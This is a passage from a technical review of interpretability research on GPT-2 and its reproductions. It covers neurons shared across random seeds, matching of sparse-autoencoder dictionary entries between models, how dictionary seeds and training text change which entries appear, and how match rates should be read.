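The semantic family matters most for comparing corpora, but it is also the hardest to count because most subjects have no ready-made label. Gurnee and colleagues found many semantic neurons but didn't estimate their share. All five models were also trained on the same text, so the fact that they share a neuron for Canada doesn't show that a model trained on another corpus would have one.

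Other shared neurons are easier to understand from their effects on the output. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the token table gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every possible next token. In later layers, "prediction" neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and "suppression" neurons lower them. In all five medium models, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters have largely the same pattern. This is one of the few results in the paper that holds for a different training corpus, and it does so despite several differences in architecture.

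Gurnee and colleagues also found "entropy" neurons, which control the model's confidence. These neurons add a large vector to the residual stream that has almost no direct effect on the output scores. The final normalisation step then rescales the whole stream, which shrinks everything else in it and makes the prediction less certain. Other neurons make an attention head attend to the first token of the text. In the medium model, the typical head's output vector is about 19 times smaller when it attends there than elsewhere, so these neurons in effect switch the head off. These roles have no obvious connection to any subject, and they seem likely to appear whatever the corpus.

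### When shared neurons appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the same five small Stanford models during training. They don't name the training corpus, but the models were trained on OpenWebText. They measured activations on 5 million tokens of the Pile, with its copyrighted parts removed, and reported the share of universal neurons at three checkpoints and three thresholds.

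| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the sharing was already present a quarter of the way through training. The threshold affects the figure much more than the checkpoint does, so "about 5%" partly reflects the choice of threshold.

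Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately to get 5.71% at 300,000 steps, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores over four pairs to get 4.16% for the finished models. Because the methods differ, the lower figure doesn't mean that sharing declined at the end of training. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would count as universal in two of the four pairs, but its average, 0.475, would be below the threshold.

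More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The share was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. If this early stability is general, the original GPT-2's much longer training may have changed these neurons less than the rest of the network. No one has checked this on OpenAI's weights, which have no public intermediate checkpoints.

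Nandan and colleagues also set groups of neurons to zero and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing the others had little effect.

That last result is hard to accept as described, because non-universal neurons make up about 94% of the total and removing them all would leave the model with almost no working MLPs. The paper calls them controls, which could mean that only a smaller sample was removed, but elsewhere it describes removing all of them. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the universal neurons matter, but only weak evidence that the rest are unimportant.

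### Why features can match when neurons don't

Because a feature can involve many neurons at once, models with the same architecture and training text may share many features even though only 4% of their neurons match.

Suppose two models represent the same two properties, f and g, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the first model, one neuron represents f and another represents g. In the second, one neuron represents (f + g)/√2 and the other (f − g)/√2. Every neuron in one model has a correlation of ±0.71 with every neuron in the other, so no neuron has a clear match in the other model. A linear probe could still recover f or g perfectly from either model. If each neuron in the second model mixed 25 such properties equally, the correlations would fall to 1/√25, or 0.2, with no loss of information.

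The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which probably explains why Gurnee and colleagues found any clear matches. No such function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so there is less reason to expect those to match across models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine Pythia-70m models trained with different seeds and concludes that their residual streams are related by what look like random rotations. Such rotations would stop a dictionary from transferring between models even where the features are the same.

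Shared neurons therefore set a lower limit on shared features. Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour, and proposed repeating the experiment with dictionaries.

### Matching dictionary entries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for several pairs of models. None of the pairs included GPT-2, and none consisted of two models that differed only in their seeds. Their method has four steps:

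1. Run the same OpenWebText passages through both models and record when each dictionary entry is active.
2. Pair each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other whose activity has the highest correlation with it.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs whose five strongest tokens have no word in common, and cases where several entries have the same partner.
4. Compare how the remaining entries' directions are arranged in the two models.

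The last step uses two scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two directions within each model, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, then calculates the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. Rotating a model's directions doesn't change these distances, so it doesn't affect the score. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the weighted sums of those dimensions that correlate most strongly between the models, and averages the correlations. SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because it also allows stretching. As a control, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and recalculated both scores.

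For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, SVCCA was 0.70 for matched pairs and 0.009 for shuffled ones. RSA was 0.195 for matched pairs and almost zero for shuffled ones. The matched directions clearly correspond, but the distances among directions agree only loosely across the two models.

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of entries with related meanings. The table gives SVCCA scores for matched pairs, followed by the average for shuffled pairs. The Pythia columns compare layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and the Gemma columns compare layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

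| Group | Pythia: entries | Pythia: matched / shuffled | Gemma: entries | Gemma: matched / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 / 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 / 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 / 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 / 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 / 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 / 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 / 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 / 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 / 0.12 |

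All the matched scores are well above their controls, although in Gemma about 7% of shuffled pairings scored as high as the matched countries. Small groups get higher scores by chance, so the 0.83 for emotions is less impressive than it seems next to the 0.59 for time.

These results describe only the entries that passed the filters, typically about 20% of the pairs. They also favour common features. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues used at most 30,000 tokens of text, fewer than the 32,768 entries in each dictionary. An entry for one website's subscription notice might never have been active in so little text, and the method can't match an entry that is never active. The method is therefore worst at finding the features most likely to depend on the corpus.

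As a second control, Lan and colleagues trained a dictionary on a Pythia-70m with random weights except for the token embeddings. It had little in common with a dictionary for the trained model, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. The shared structure therefore seems to come from what the models learned and not just from patterns in the text. However, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed for the team's own dictionaries of trained models, probably because these were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the published ones. These weaker dictionaries may explain part of the low similarity to the random model.

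The dictionaries themselves are a large source of variation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two dictionaries trained on the same Llama model with different seeds shared only 30% of their entries. The entries that don't recur may still describe the same regions of activation space, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which includes tests on GPT-2. Two models can therefore have the same features even if few of their dictionary entries match.

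Models with different architectures can apparently also share features. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared dictionaries for a Transformer and a Mamba model and found that most features were similar. This gives some support to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' suggestion that the two architectures learn similar representations when their losses match. Chen, Merullo and colleagues used affine maps between the residual streams of small and large language models and reached a similar conclusion in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

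### Attention heads across seeds

Neurons and dictionary entries leave out much of what attention does. The best-known example is the induction head. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, describes it as a circuit that finds earlier instances of the current token and predicts that whatever followed last time will follow again. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared in a text, the circuit makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie".

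*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model with two attention layers and no MLPs, trained on a subset of the Pile. For each token in context, the paper estimates how the loss on that token varies with the overall loss when the weights of one attention head change slightly. The model's 16 heads give 16 numbers per token, which the paper reduces to a point on a two-dimensional map. In all four seeds, tokens that an induction head could predict gathered in similar parts of the map, as did numbers, word endings and spaces. The comparison between seeds was mainly visual, and a model this small may have fewer ways to predict the next token than GPT-2 does.

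An attention head's location is less predictable than its function. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from several random seeds. These heads developed on very similar schedules across seeds, but their positions in the network were less consistent.

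This affects how researchers should look for GPT-2's circuits in a reproduction. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. A reproduction could have the same classes of heads in different positions, so testing the same 26 positions would not show whether it has the circuit. A head's number within its layer is also arbitrary, since reordering the heads and their weights leaves the output unchanged.

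### Changing the corpus

All the GPT-2 comparisons so far hold the corpus fixed. The closest experiment that varies it is a study of grammar by Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. They trained four seeds of a reduced GPT-2 (4 layers, width 512) on Wikipedia and books. They also trained one more model on each of three other corpora: news, film and television subtitles, and a 3-billion-word sample of OpenWebText.

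The test was BLiMP, a set of 67 grammatical tasks with 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, the model should give "Galileo had talked to Bell" a higher probability than "This car had talked to Bell". The correlation between two models' accuracies across the 67 tasks measures whether they tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

Models that differed only in their seeds had extremely high correlations after 10,000 steps. Changing the corpus lowered the correlation more than changing the seed did, but the effect of the corpus shrank as training continued. Similar accuracy does not automatically produce this agreement, because simple models based on counts of five-word sequences did not follow the same pattern even when their average accuracy was close.

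The study measured only behaviour. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that two models could be similar by their definition and still have completely different weights and activations. They also had only one model per extra corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the effect of the corpus varies with the seed.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, came closer to measuring internal differences. They trained models with BERT's architecture on seven specialised collections, including film reviews, news, online comments and medical abstracts. They then fitted linear probes to the models' activations for nine classification tasks, using only 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. In most cases, a model trained on text from the same source as the task did about as well as standard BERT, even though BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and the medical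 collection, for example, had only 1.8 million. The exception was the model trained on a collection of short questions, which had 56,000 words.

When the training text and the task came from different sources, the results were mixed. To explain them, the authors measured n-gram coverage, the share of the task's distinct short word sequences that also occur in the training text:

coverage = |N_task ∩ N_corpus| / |N_task|

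For models that started from standard BERT and were trained further on a specialised collection, the rank correlation between coverage and the improvement in probe performance was 0.74 over all the tasks. Probes for a subject therefore tend to improve more when the training text uses that subject's vocabulary and phrases.

The same relationship would probably produce smaller differences among GPT-2 reproductions. OpenWebText and FineWeb are both broad and should cover most of the phrases in an ordinary news or sentiment task. Differences would probably be larger for material that only one corpus contains, such as program code, which FineWeb's curly-bracket rule mostly removes. The size of the effect may also not carry over from BERT to GPT-2, because BERT learns by filling in hidden words.

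Abilities that aren't tied to a subject seem to depend less on the training text. *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) reports experiments on small BERT and DeBERTa models trained on different kinds of text, including Amazon reviews and five-sentence stories. When the models were fine-tuned on tasks such as recognising palindromes and odd numbers, they benefited from pretraining, whatever topics the text covered. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this doesn't show that the models had the same features beforehand.

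*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports that about 100 million words are enough for models to learn most of the linguistic features it probes for, but that tasks requiring understanding need far more. Every GPT-2 reproduction discussed here was trained on billions of tokens, so all of them should have had enough text to learn basic syntax.

Two other papers offer designs that researchers could adapt for GPT-2. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes small models trained on natural text with 0.1% synthetic data mixed in. The natural text and the synthetic data could each have either the usual word distribution, in which a few items are very common, or a uniform one. At every checkpoint, a logistic regression predicted the model's choice between two entities from their frequency, position and value. Fitting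 the regression with each combination of these cues showed which ones the model relied on. Only the statistics of the data varied, so a change in which cues the model used is easier to attribute to those statistics than a difference between FineWeb and OpenWebText models would be.

Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, propose training dictionaries on models that have the same architecture and training budget but are trained on different languages, then matching the dictionary entries by their activity. The abstract gives no results. The same approach would suit models trained on OpenWebText and FineWeb, and matching would be easier because both corpora are in English.

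### Original weights against reproductions

No published study seems to match neurons, dictionary entries or circuits between OpenAI's weights and a reproduction trained on OpenWebText or FineWeb. Smaller comparisons, such as of position embeddings or activation sizes, may exist in blog posts or code repositories, where they would be easy to miss.

Choshen and colleagues compared models indirectly, by calculating how closely their small models' grammar scores matched those of several finished models, including a large GPT-2. GPT-2 was the least similar of the neural models they tested. They suspected that the training text was the cause, so they repeated the comparison with a small model trained on OpenWebText, which they mistakenly described as GPT-2's own corpus. GPT-2 was still the least similar. Its size is a likely reason, because their models usually resembled others with about the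 same average accuracy, and GPT-2's accuracy was much higher. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenWebText is a poor substitute for WebText.

The only internal detail reported for a FineWeb-Edu reproduction is in submarat's model card, which describes an induction head forming at layer 11 within roughly the first 2 billion tokens. Layer 11 is the last layer if the count starts at 0 and the second-to-last if it starts at 1. The card includes no measurement, and a single run can't show whether the corpus affected where the head formed. Still, the report suggests that this basic copying mechanism can develop on text with almost no fiction or chat.

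The most useful next experiment would be to repeat Gurnee and colleagues' calculation with OpenAI's small model in place of Stanford's model a, which would require no training. If about 4% of its neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5, the corpus and all the other differences together would have had little effect on how many neurons the models share. If only 1% did, the possible causes would include the corpus, training length and Stanford's changes to attention.

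Isolating the effect of the corpus would require new models that differ only in corpus and seed. Karpathy's llm.c run cost about $20, so training five seeds on OpenWebText and five on FineWeb would cost about $200. The effect of the corpus would be the difference between the average match for models trained on the same corpus and the average match for models trained on different corpora.

### Which features probably depend on the corpus

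The evidence supports different expectations for different kinds of feature. The table's middle column lists measurements, none of which directly compare the original weights with a reproduction, and the right-hand column lists inferences.

| Kind of feature | What researchers have measured | Likely result for GPT-2 and its reproductions |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity and position | Gurnee and colleagues found shared neurons across seeds on OpenWebText | Mostly shared, except for tokens that are rare in one corpus |
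| Copying | Four seeds of a tiny attention-only model had similar induction structure | Shared, though possibly in different layers |
| Syntax | Shared neurons across seeds; similar grammar scores across corpora in Choshen and colleagues' tests | Mostly shared |
| Confidence and suppression | Shared neurons across seeds; a similar pattern of suppression in Pythia | Mostly shared |
| Broad topics | Shared neurons across seeds; matching dictionary entries in Pythia and Gemma; probe quality that followed word overlap in BERT | Shared if both corpora cover the topic well, perhaps with different associations |
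| Particular sites, formats and events | No direct measurements | Most likely to differ |

The categories overlap. For example, a neuron for closing brackets could be a syntax neuron in a model trained on a lot of program code, but respond only to parentheses in a model that wasn't.

Whether two models share a feature probably depends as much on how often the pattern occurs in their training data as on what kind of pattern it is. Commas, plurals and repeated names are very common in every web corpus, so a model that handles them badly has a higher loss on almost every document. Learning one website's footer lowers the loss only on that site's pages. A dictionary entry active only on that footer is therefore among the least likely to have a counterpart in a reproduction, unless the reproduction's corpus also contains the footer many times.

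## How much dictionaries differ on one and the same model

A reproduction's dictionary can lack the footer entry even if the reproduction represents the footer just as the original GPT-2 does. A second dictionary trained on the original might lack it too. A dictionary's contents depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from and partly on the text its maker runs through the model. A researcher who ignores either effect could mistake it for a difference between models.

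### The text behind the public dictionaries

A GPT-2 dictionary need not be trained on WebText. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained a set of 12 dictionaries, one per layer, on OpenWebText. The set's model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary entries, both list the same corpus.

At least two other public sets of dictionaries were trained on OpenWebText. One is *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders*, a collection on Hugging Face. The other comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) and contains dictionaries of eight sizes trained on the same layer.

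| Set | Part of GPT-2 small | Entries | Text | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Residual stream, 12 layers | 24,576 | OpenWebText | 300 million |
| Leask and colleagues | Residual stream, layer 8 | 768 to 98,304 | OpenWebText | 300 million |
| *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* | Residual stream and MLP outputs, 12 layers | Given in the file names | OpenWebText | 1 billion |
| OpenAI, earlier set | MLPs, 12 layers | 32,768 | Not named | About 64 million |
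| OpenAI, later set | Residual stream, mainly layer 8 | Various | Not named in the account of training | Eight passes over 6.4 billion for the ReLU versions |

OpenAI's documentation is less informative. The README of the earlier set, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, gives a token count of 6.4 billion but doesn't name the corpus. The later set comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), whose sections on set-up and training cover the layer, the sequence length and the optimiser, but not the source of the text. OpenAI is the only organisation that could have used WebText, and Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, also worked on the 2024 paper. The token count doesn't show which corpus OpenAI used, because WebText and OpenWebText are both probably large enough to supply that many tokens.

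Bloom's dictionaries have therefore processed WebText only where it overlaps with OpenWebText. This makes an entry for a stock phrase weaker evidence that WebText held thousands of copies of it. The entry suggests that the phrase was common in the dictionary's training text. GPT-2 may respond distinctively to a phrase that was rare in its own training data, because it has learned the individual words. Conversely, a footer that appears thousands of times in WebText but never in OpenWebText is unlikely to get an entry of its own.

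Bloom's figures allow a rough estimate of how common a phrase must be for a dictionary to learn it. In a good dictionary, most entries are active on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 tokens. At the rare end, an entry would be active on 3,000 of the 300 million training tokens. If it were active on every token of a ten-token footer, the training tokens would have to include 300 copies of that footer. Bloom used about 3.3% of OpenWebText, so the whole corpus would need about 9,000 copies, or one for every 900 documents. A dictionary can learn rarer phrases than this, but it would have little chance of learning a footer with only a few hundred copies in the whole corpus.

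The training sequences were also short. Bloom used at most 128 tokens at a time, as did Leask and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues used 64, although GPT-2 can process 1,024. Bloom reports a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 small, compared with Karpathy's 3.12 on OpenWebText. The shorter sequences probably explain the difference, since a model predicts better with more context. These dictionaries could not learn entries that depend on something several hundred tokens back.

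### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose measured the effect of the random seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries with 32,768 entries each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. For both, they used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

Dictionaries of the same model share its coordinates, which makes their directions directly comparable. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

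cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a similarity within 0.1 of zero. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

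Only 42% of the entries passed. Across nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the entries in one still had no match in any of the other eight. The proportion of shared entries fell with dictionary size and with the number of entries active at once, and rose with longer training. Dictionary size may therefore help explain the 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose dictionary had 131,000 entries.

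The best seed baseline for GPT-2 comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries at layer 7. Each had 16,384 entries and saw the same billion tokens of FineWeb in the same order. For each entry i in one dictionary, they calculated:

pᵢ = (number of the other 95 dictionaries with a match for entry i) / 95

Two entries matched if their decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. The average of pᵢ was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries shared about three-quarters of their entries. This is much higher than 42%, but these dictionaries were half the size and came from a different model, and a match did not require similar encoder directions.

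The average conceals a wide spread. About half the entries were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The type of dictionary made a large difference:

| Type of dictionary | Entries active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
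| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest entries) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most repeatable but reconstruct activations least accurately. Bloom's dictionaries use ReLU, while OpenAI's later set mainly uses TopK, so the two sets probably need different baselines. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU dictionaries of GPT-2, and they cite earlier work in which over 90% of entries recurred.

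Unstable entries tend to be rare and superficial. On average, they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic explanations of unstable entries, compared with 11.3% for stable entries. The footer entry is rare and tied to exact wording, so it is the kind that could easily vanish when only the seed changes.

More training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at smaller amounts of data. They compared dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B with a version trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's rule:

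| Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token version, ReLU | Shared, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the large version. Good reconstruction therefore does not prove that two dictionaries have matching entries, just as equal loss does not prove that two models have matching features.

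These figures are probably too high to serve as a seed baseline. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the entry has the same number in both dictionaries, such as 2782. With at least 16,384 entries in each dictionary, that would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about earlier matches between layers of Gemma 2, after learning that Google DeepMind had used one seed for its whole published collection.

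Pooling several runs can make a dictionary more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected entries from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. However, the method requires training many dictionaries first, and an entry missing from most of them is unlikely to be kept. It would make common features easier to compare between models but could discard an entry for the footer.

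### Changing only the dictionary's text

The clearest test of how training text affects a dictionary concerns refusal in a chat model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both dictionaries had 32,768 entries and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers wrapped the Pile text in the model's chat format.

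| Dictionary's text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile | Extra loss on chats | Extra loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Extra loss is how much the model's loss rises when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. Each dictionary does better on the kind of text it was trained on, but neither fails on the other kind.

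The difference is larger for a specific feature. The refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Because a dictionary rebuilds each activation as x̂ = Dz + d, the constant d cancels out of its version of that difference:

r̂ = D (average z on harmful − average z on harmless)

Each dictionary can express the refusal direction as a weighted sum of its entries. Kissane and colleagues took the entries with the largest weights, refitted those weights, and measured how closely the sum matched the true direction. The sum needed more than 32 entries from the Pile dictionary to match it more closely than a single entry from the chat dictionary did. That chat entry was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest entry in the Pile dictionary was active on words such as "bomb" and seemed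 to represent harm in general.

Kissane and colleagues also removed each of these two directions from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat dictionary's direction suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile dictionary's, and slightly more than removing the true refusal direction, so the chat dictionary's entry evidently describes something the model uses.

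Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary on each text, so their comparison doesn't show how much dictionaries vary by seed. An unlucky seed could explain why the Pile dictionary lacks a good refusal entry. But the same pattern appeared when they trained another pair on the base model, the version without chat training. The base model's dictionary trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's dictionary trained on the Pile did. For this feature, the dictionary's training text mattered more than which of the two closely related models was used.

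They attribute this to the rarity of requests for harmful help in the Pile, which means a dictionary with limited space gains little from an entry for them. They cite earlier reports of the same effect, including one in which extra text about bioweapons produced more entries on that subject. A dictionary's entries may also work unreliably outside the text used to select them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that Gemma 2 entries indicating whether a question was answerable gave inconsistent results on other kinds of questions.

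WebText, OpenWebText and FineWeb differ far less than the Pile and chats do, so the choice among them should matter less for most entries in a GPT-2 dictionary. The exceptions are likely to be entries for material that one corpus mostly lacks. A dictionary trained on FineWeb, such as those of Gerasimov and colleagues, would probably have fewer entries for program code than Bloom's, even though both describe a GPT-2 model trained on WebText. Someone who saw only the dictionaries might conclude that the models differed.

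Researchers could test this with OpenAI's released sample of WebText, which may be almost as large as the text Bloom used. If it is, they could train dictionaries on it with Bloom's settings and several seeds to see what OpenWebText misses. They could also train dictionaries on GPT-2's own output. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues in which training dictionaries on text generated by the model itself made them more consistent across seeds.

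### Reading a match rate

Suppose that two dictionaries for the original GPT-2, trained with different seeds, match on 60% of their entries, while a dictionary for the original and one for a reproduction match on 45%. Even if the two models were identical, 40% of the entries would go unmatched, so only the other 15 percentage points of the mismatch can be due to differences between the models. The 45% match therefore doesn't show that the reproduction lacks more than half of the original's features.

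Even those 15 points would not all be due to the corpus. A further comparison, between two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds, would divide them up:

| Dictionaries compared (invented figures) | Matching entries |
|---|---|
| Same model, different dictionary seeds | 60% |
| Same corpus, different model seeds | 50% |
| Original and reproduction | 45% |

By these figures, changing the model's seed accounts for a drop of 10 points. The corpus, training length and any change in architecture together account for the remaining 5 or so.

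The subtraction makes sense only if all the dictionaries have the same type, size, training text and number of tokens, and are matched by the same rule. Across separately trained models, that rule has to be based on activity, like Lan and colleagues'. The 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2 comes from cosines, so it can't serve as the baseline. Entries that are never active, which make up 20% of Bloom's dictionary for the first layer, have to be removed beforehand.

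The reproduction also needs its own baseline, which comes from comparing two dictionaries trained on it. If those two matched on only 48% of their features, a 45% match between one of them and a dictionary trained on the original would be close to the best anyone could expect.

An overall match rate is of little use for judging a single entry. Suppose the footer entry recurs in 30% of dictionaries for the original weights. Its absence from one dictionary for a reproduction would mean almost nothing, because there would be a 70% chance of that even if the models were identical. The chance of its being absent from ten dictionaries with different seeds would be only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so that result would make a real difference much more plausible. Bloom's figures suggest that ten dictionaries would cost about $15 to train, since one took three hours on hardware that cost about $10 for 20 hours.

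### Split and merged entries

Match rates may exaggerate disagreement, because two dictionaries can divide the same feature differently. One might have a single entry for days of the week, while the other has an entry for each day. If the seven day directions were perpendicular and the general entry were their scaled sum, its cosine similarity with each would be 1/√7, or 0.38. All eight entries would count as unmatched, although both dictionaries cover the same days. In a real model, the directions for the days probably overlap, which would raise the similarity, but a one-to-one rule could still match only one of the seven with the general entry.

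Dictionaries of different sizes divide features differently. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found that a dictionary's entries vary with its size and concluded that the entries are not basic units. Paulo and Belrose describe another experiment from the same work, in which a second dictionary was trained on the first one's directions and broke them down into more specific parts.

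Gerasimov and colleagues tested how such disagreement between seeds could arise by making artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were unrelated to one another, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 in almost every run, but an entry from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane but represented it with different directions.

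GPT-2's unstable entries look somewhat similar, even across dictionaries. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the spaces they occupied in different dictionaries largely overlapped. Part of that overlap is inevitable, because the unstable entries still effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a space that large. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one dictionary from their directions alone worked almost as well on other dictionaries. Its F1 score there was about 0.7, while calling every entry unstable would have scored about 0.2.

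Paulo and Belrose doubt that one form of splitting, called absorption, is the main cause of seed dependence. In absorption, a specific entry such as "lion" takes over some cases that belong to a general one such as "starts with L". Longer training increases absorption, but it also increases the overlap between seeds, which absorption should reduce. They found no absorption in their own dictionaries, although the available test was not designed for dictionaries of MLPs.

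They also found unmatched entries with clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of foreign words. This suggests that the second dictionary missed a feature, though it might have represented those citations with a combination of other entries. A clear explanation is weak evidence that an entry is a real unit of the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and many entries still received high-scoring explanations even though few recurred across seeds.

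The unstable entries matter little to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable entries from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable entries are rarely active. Removing the unstable entries still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the next-token loss. If such entries are the main cause of a low match rate between two models, the models could therefore still work in much the same way.

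This evidence doesn't show how many unmatched entries are split or merged. Researchers could estimate that by trying to predict each unmatched entry's activity from a few entries in the other dictionary. The seven entries for single days would predict the general day entry almost perfectly. If no small group of entries could predict when the footer entry was active, the other dictionary would probably have missed the footer.

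## Using dictionaries and probes from OpenAI's weights on a reproduction

Training a new dictionary on a reproduction costs about $1.50 by Bloom's figures, so saving money is not the main reason to reuse a dictionary made for OpenAI's weights. The better reason is that its entries already have labels, which anyone can look up on Neuronpedia. Those labels can't be carried over to a new dictionary by entry number, because entry 5,000 of the new one has no connection with entry 5,000 of the old one.

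A tool made for the original weights could still be valid for a reproduction in four senses:

- It works unchanged. Someone runs the dictionary or probe on the reproduction's activations and gets correct results.
- It works after conversion. A fitted affine map turns the reproduction's activations into the original's, and the tool works on the converted activations.
- Retraining finds the same features. A new dictionary trained on the reproduction has entries that are active on the same tokens.
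- The general claim holds. If a researcher used the tool to show that GPT-2 small represents days of the week and relies on them in its predictions, the same is true of the reproduction.

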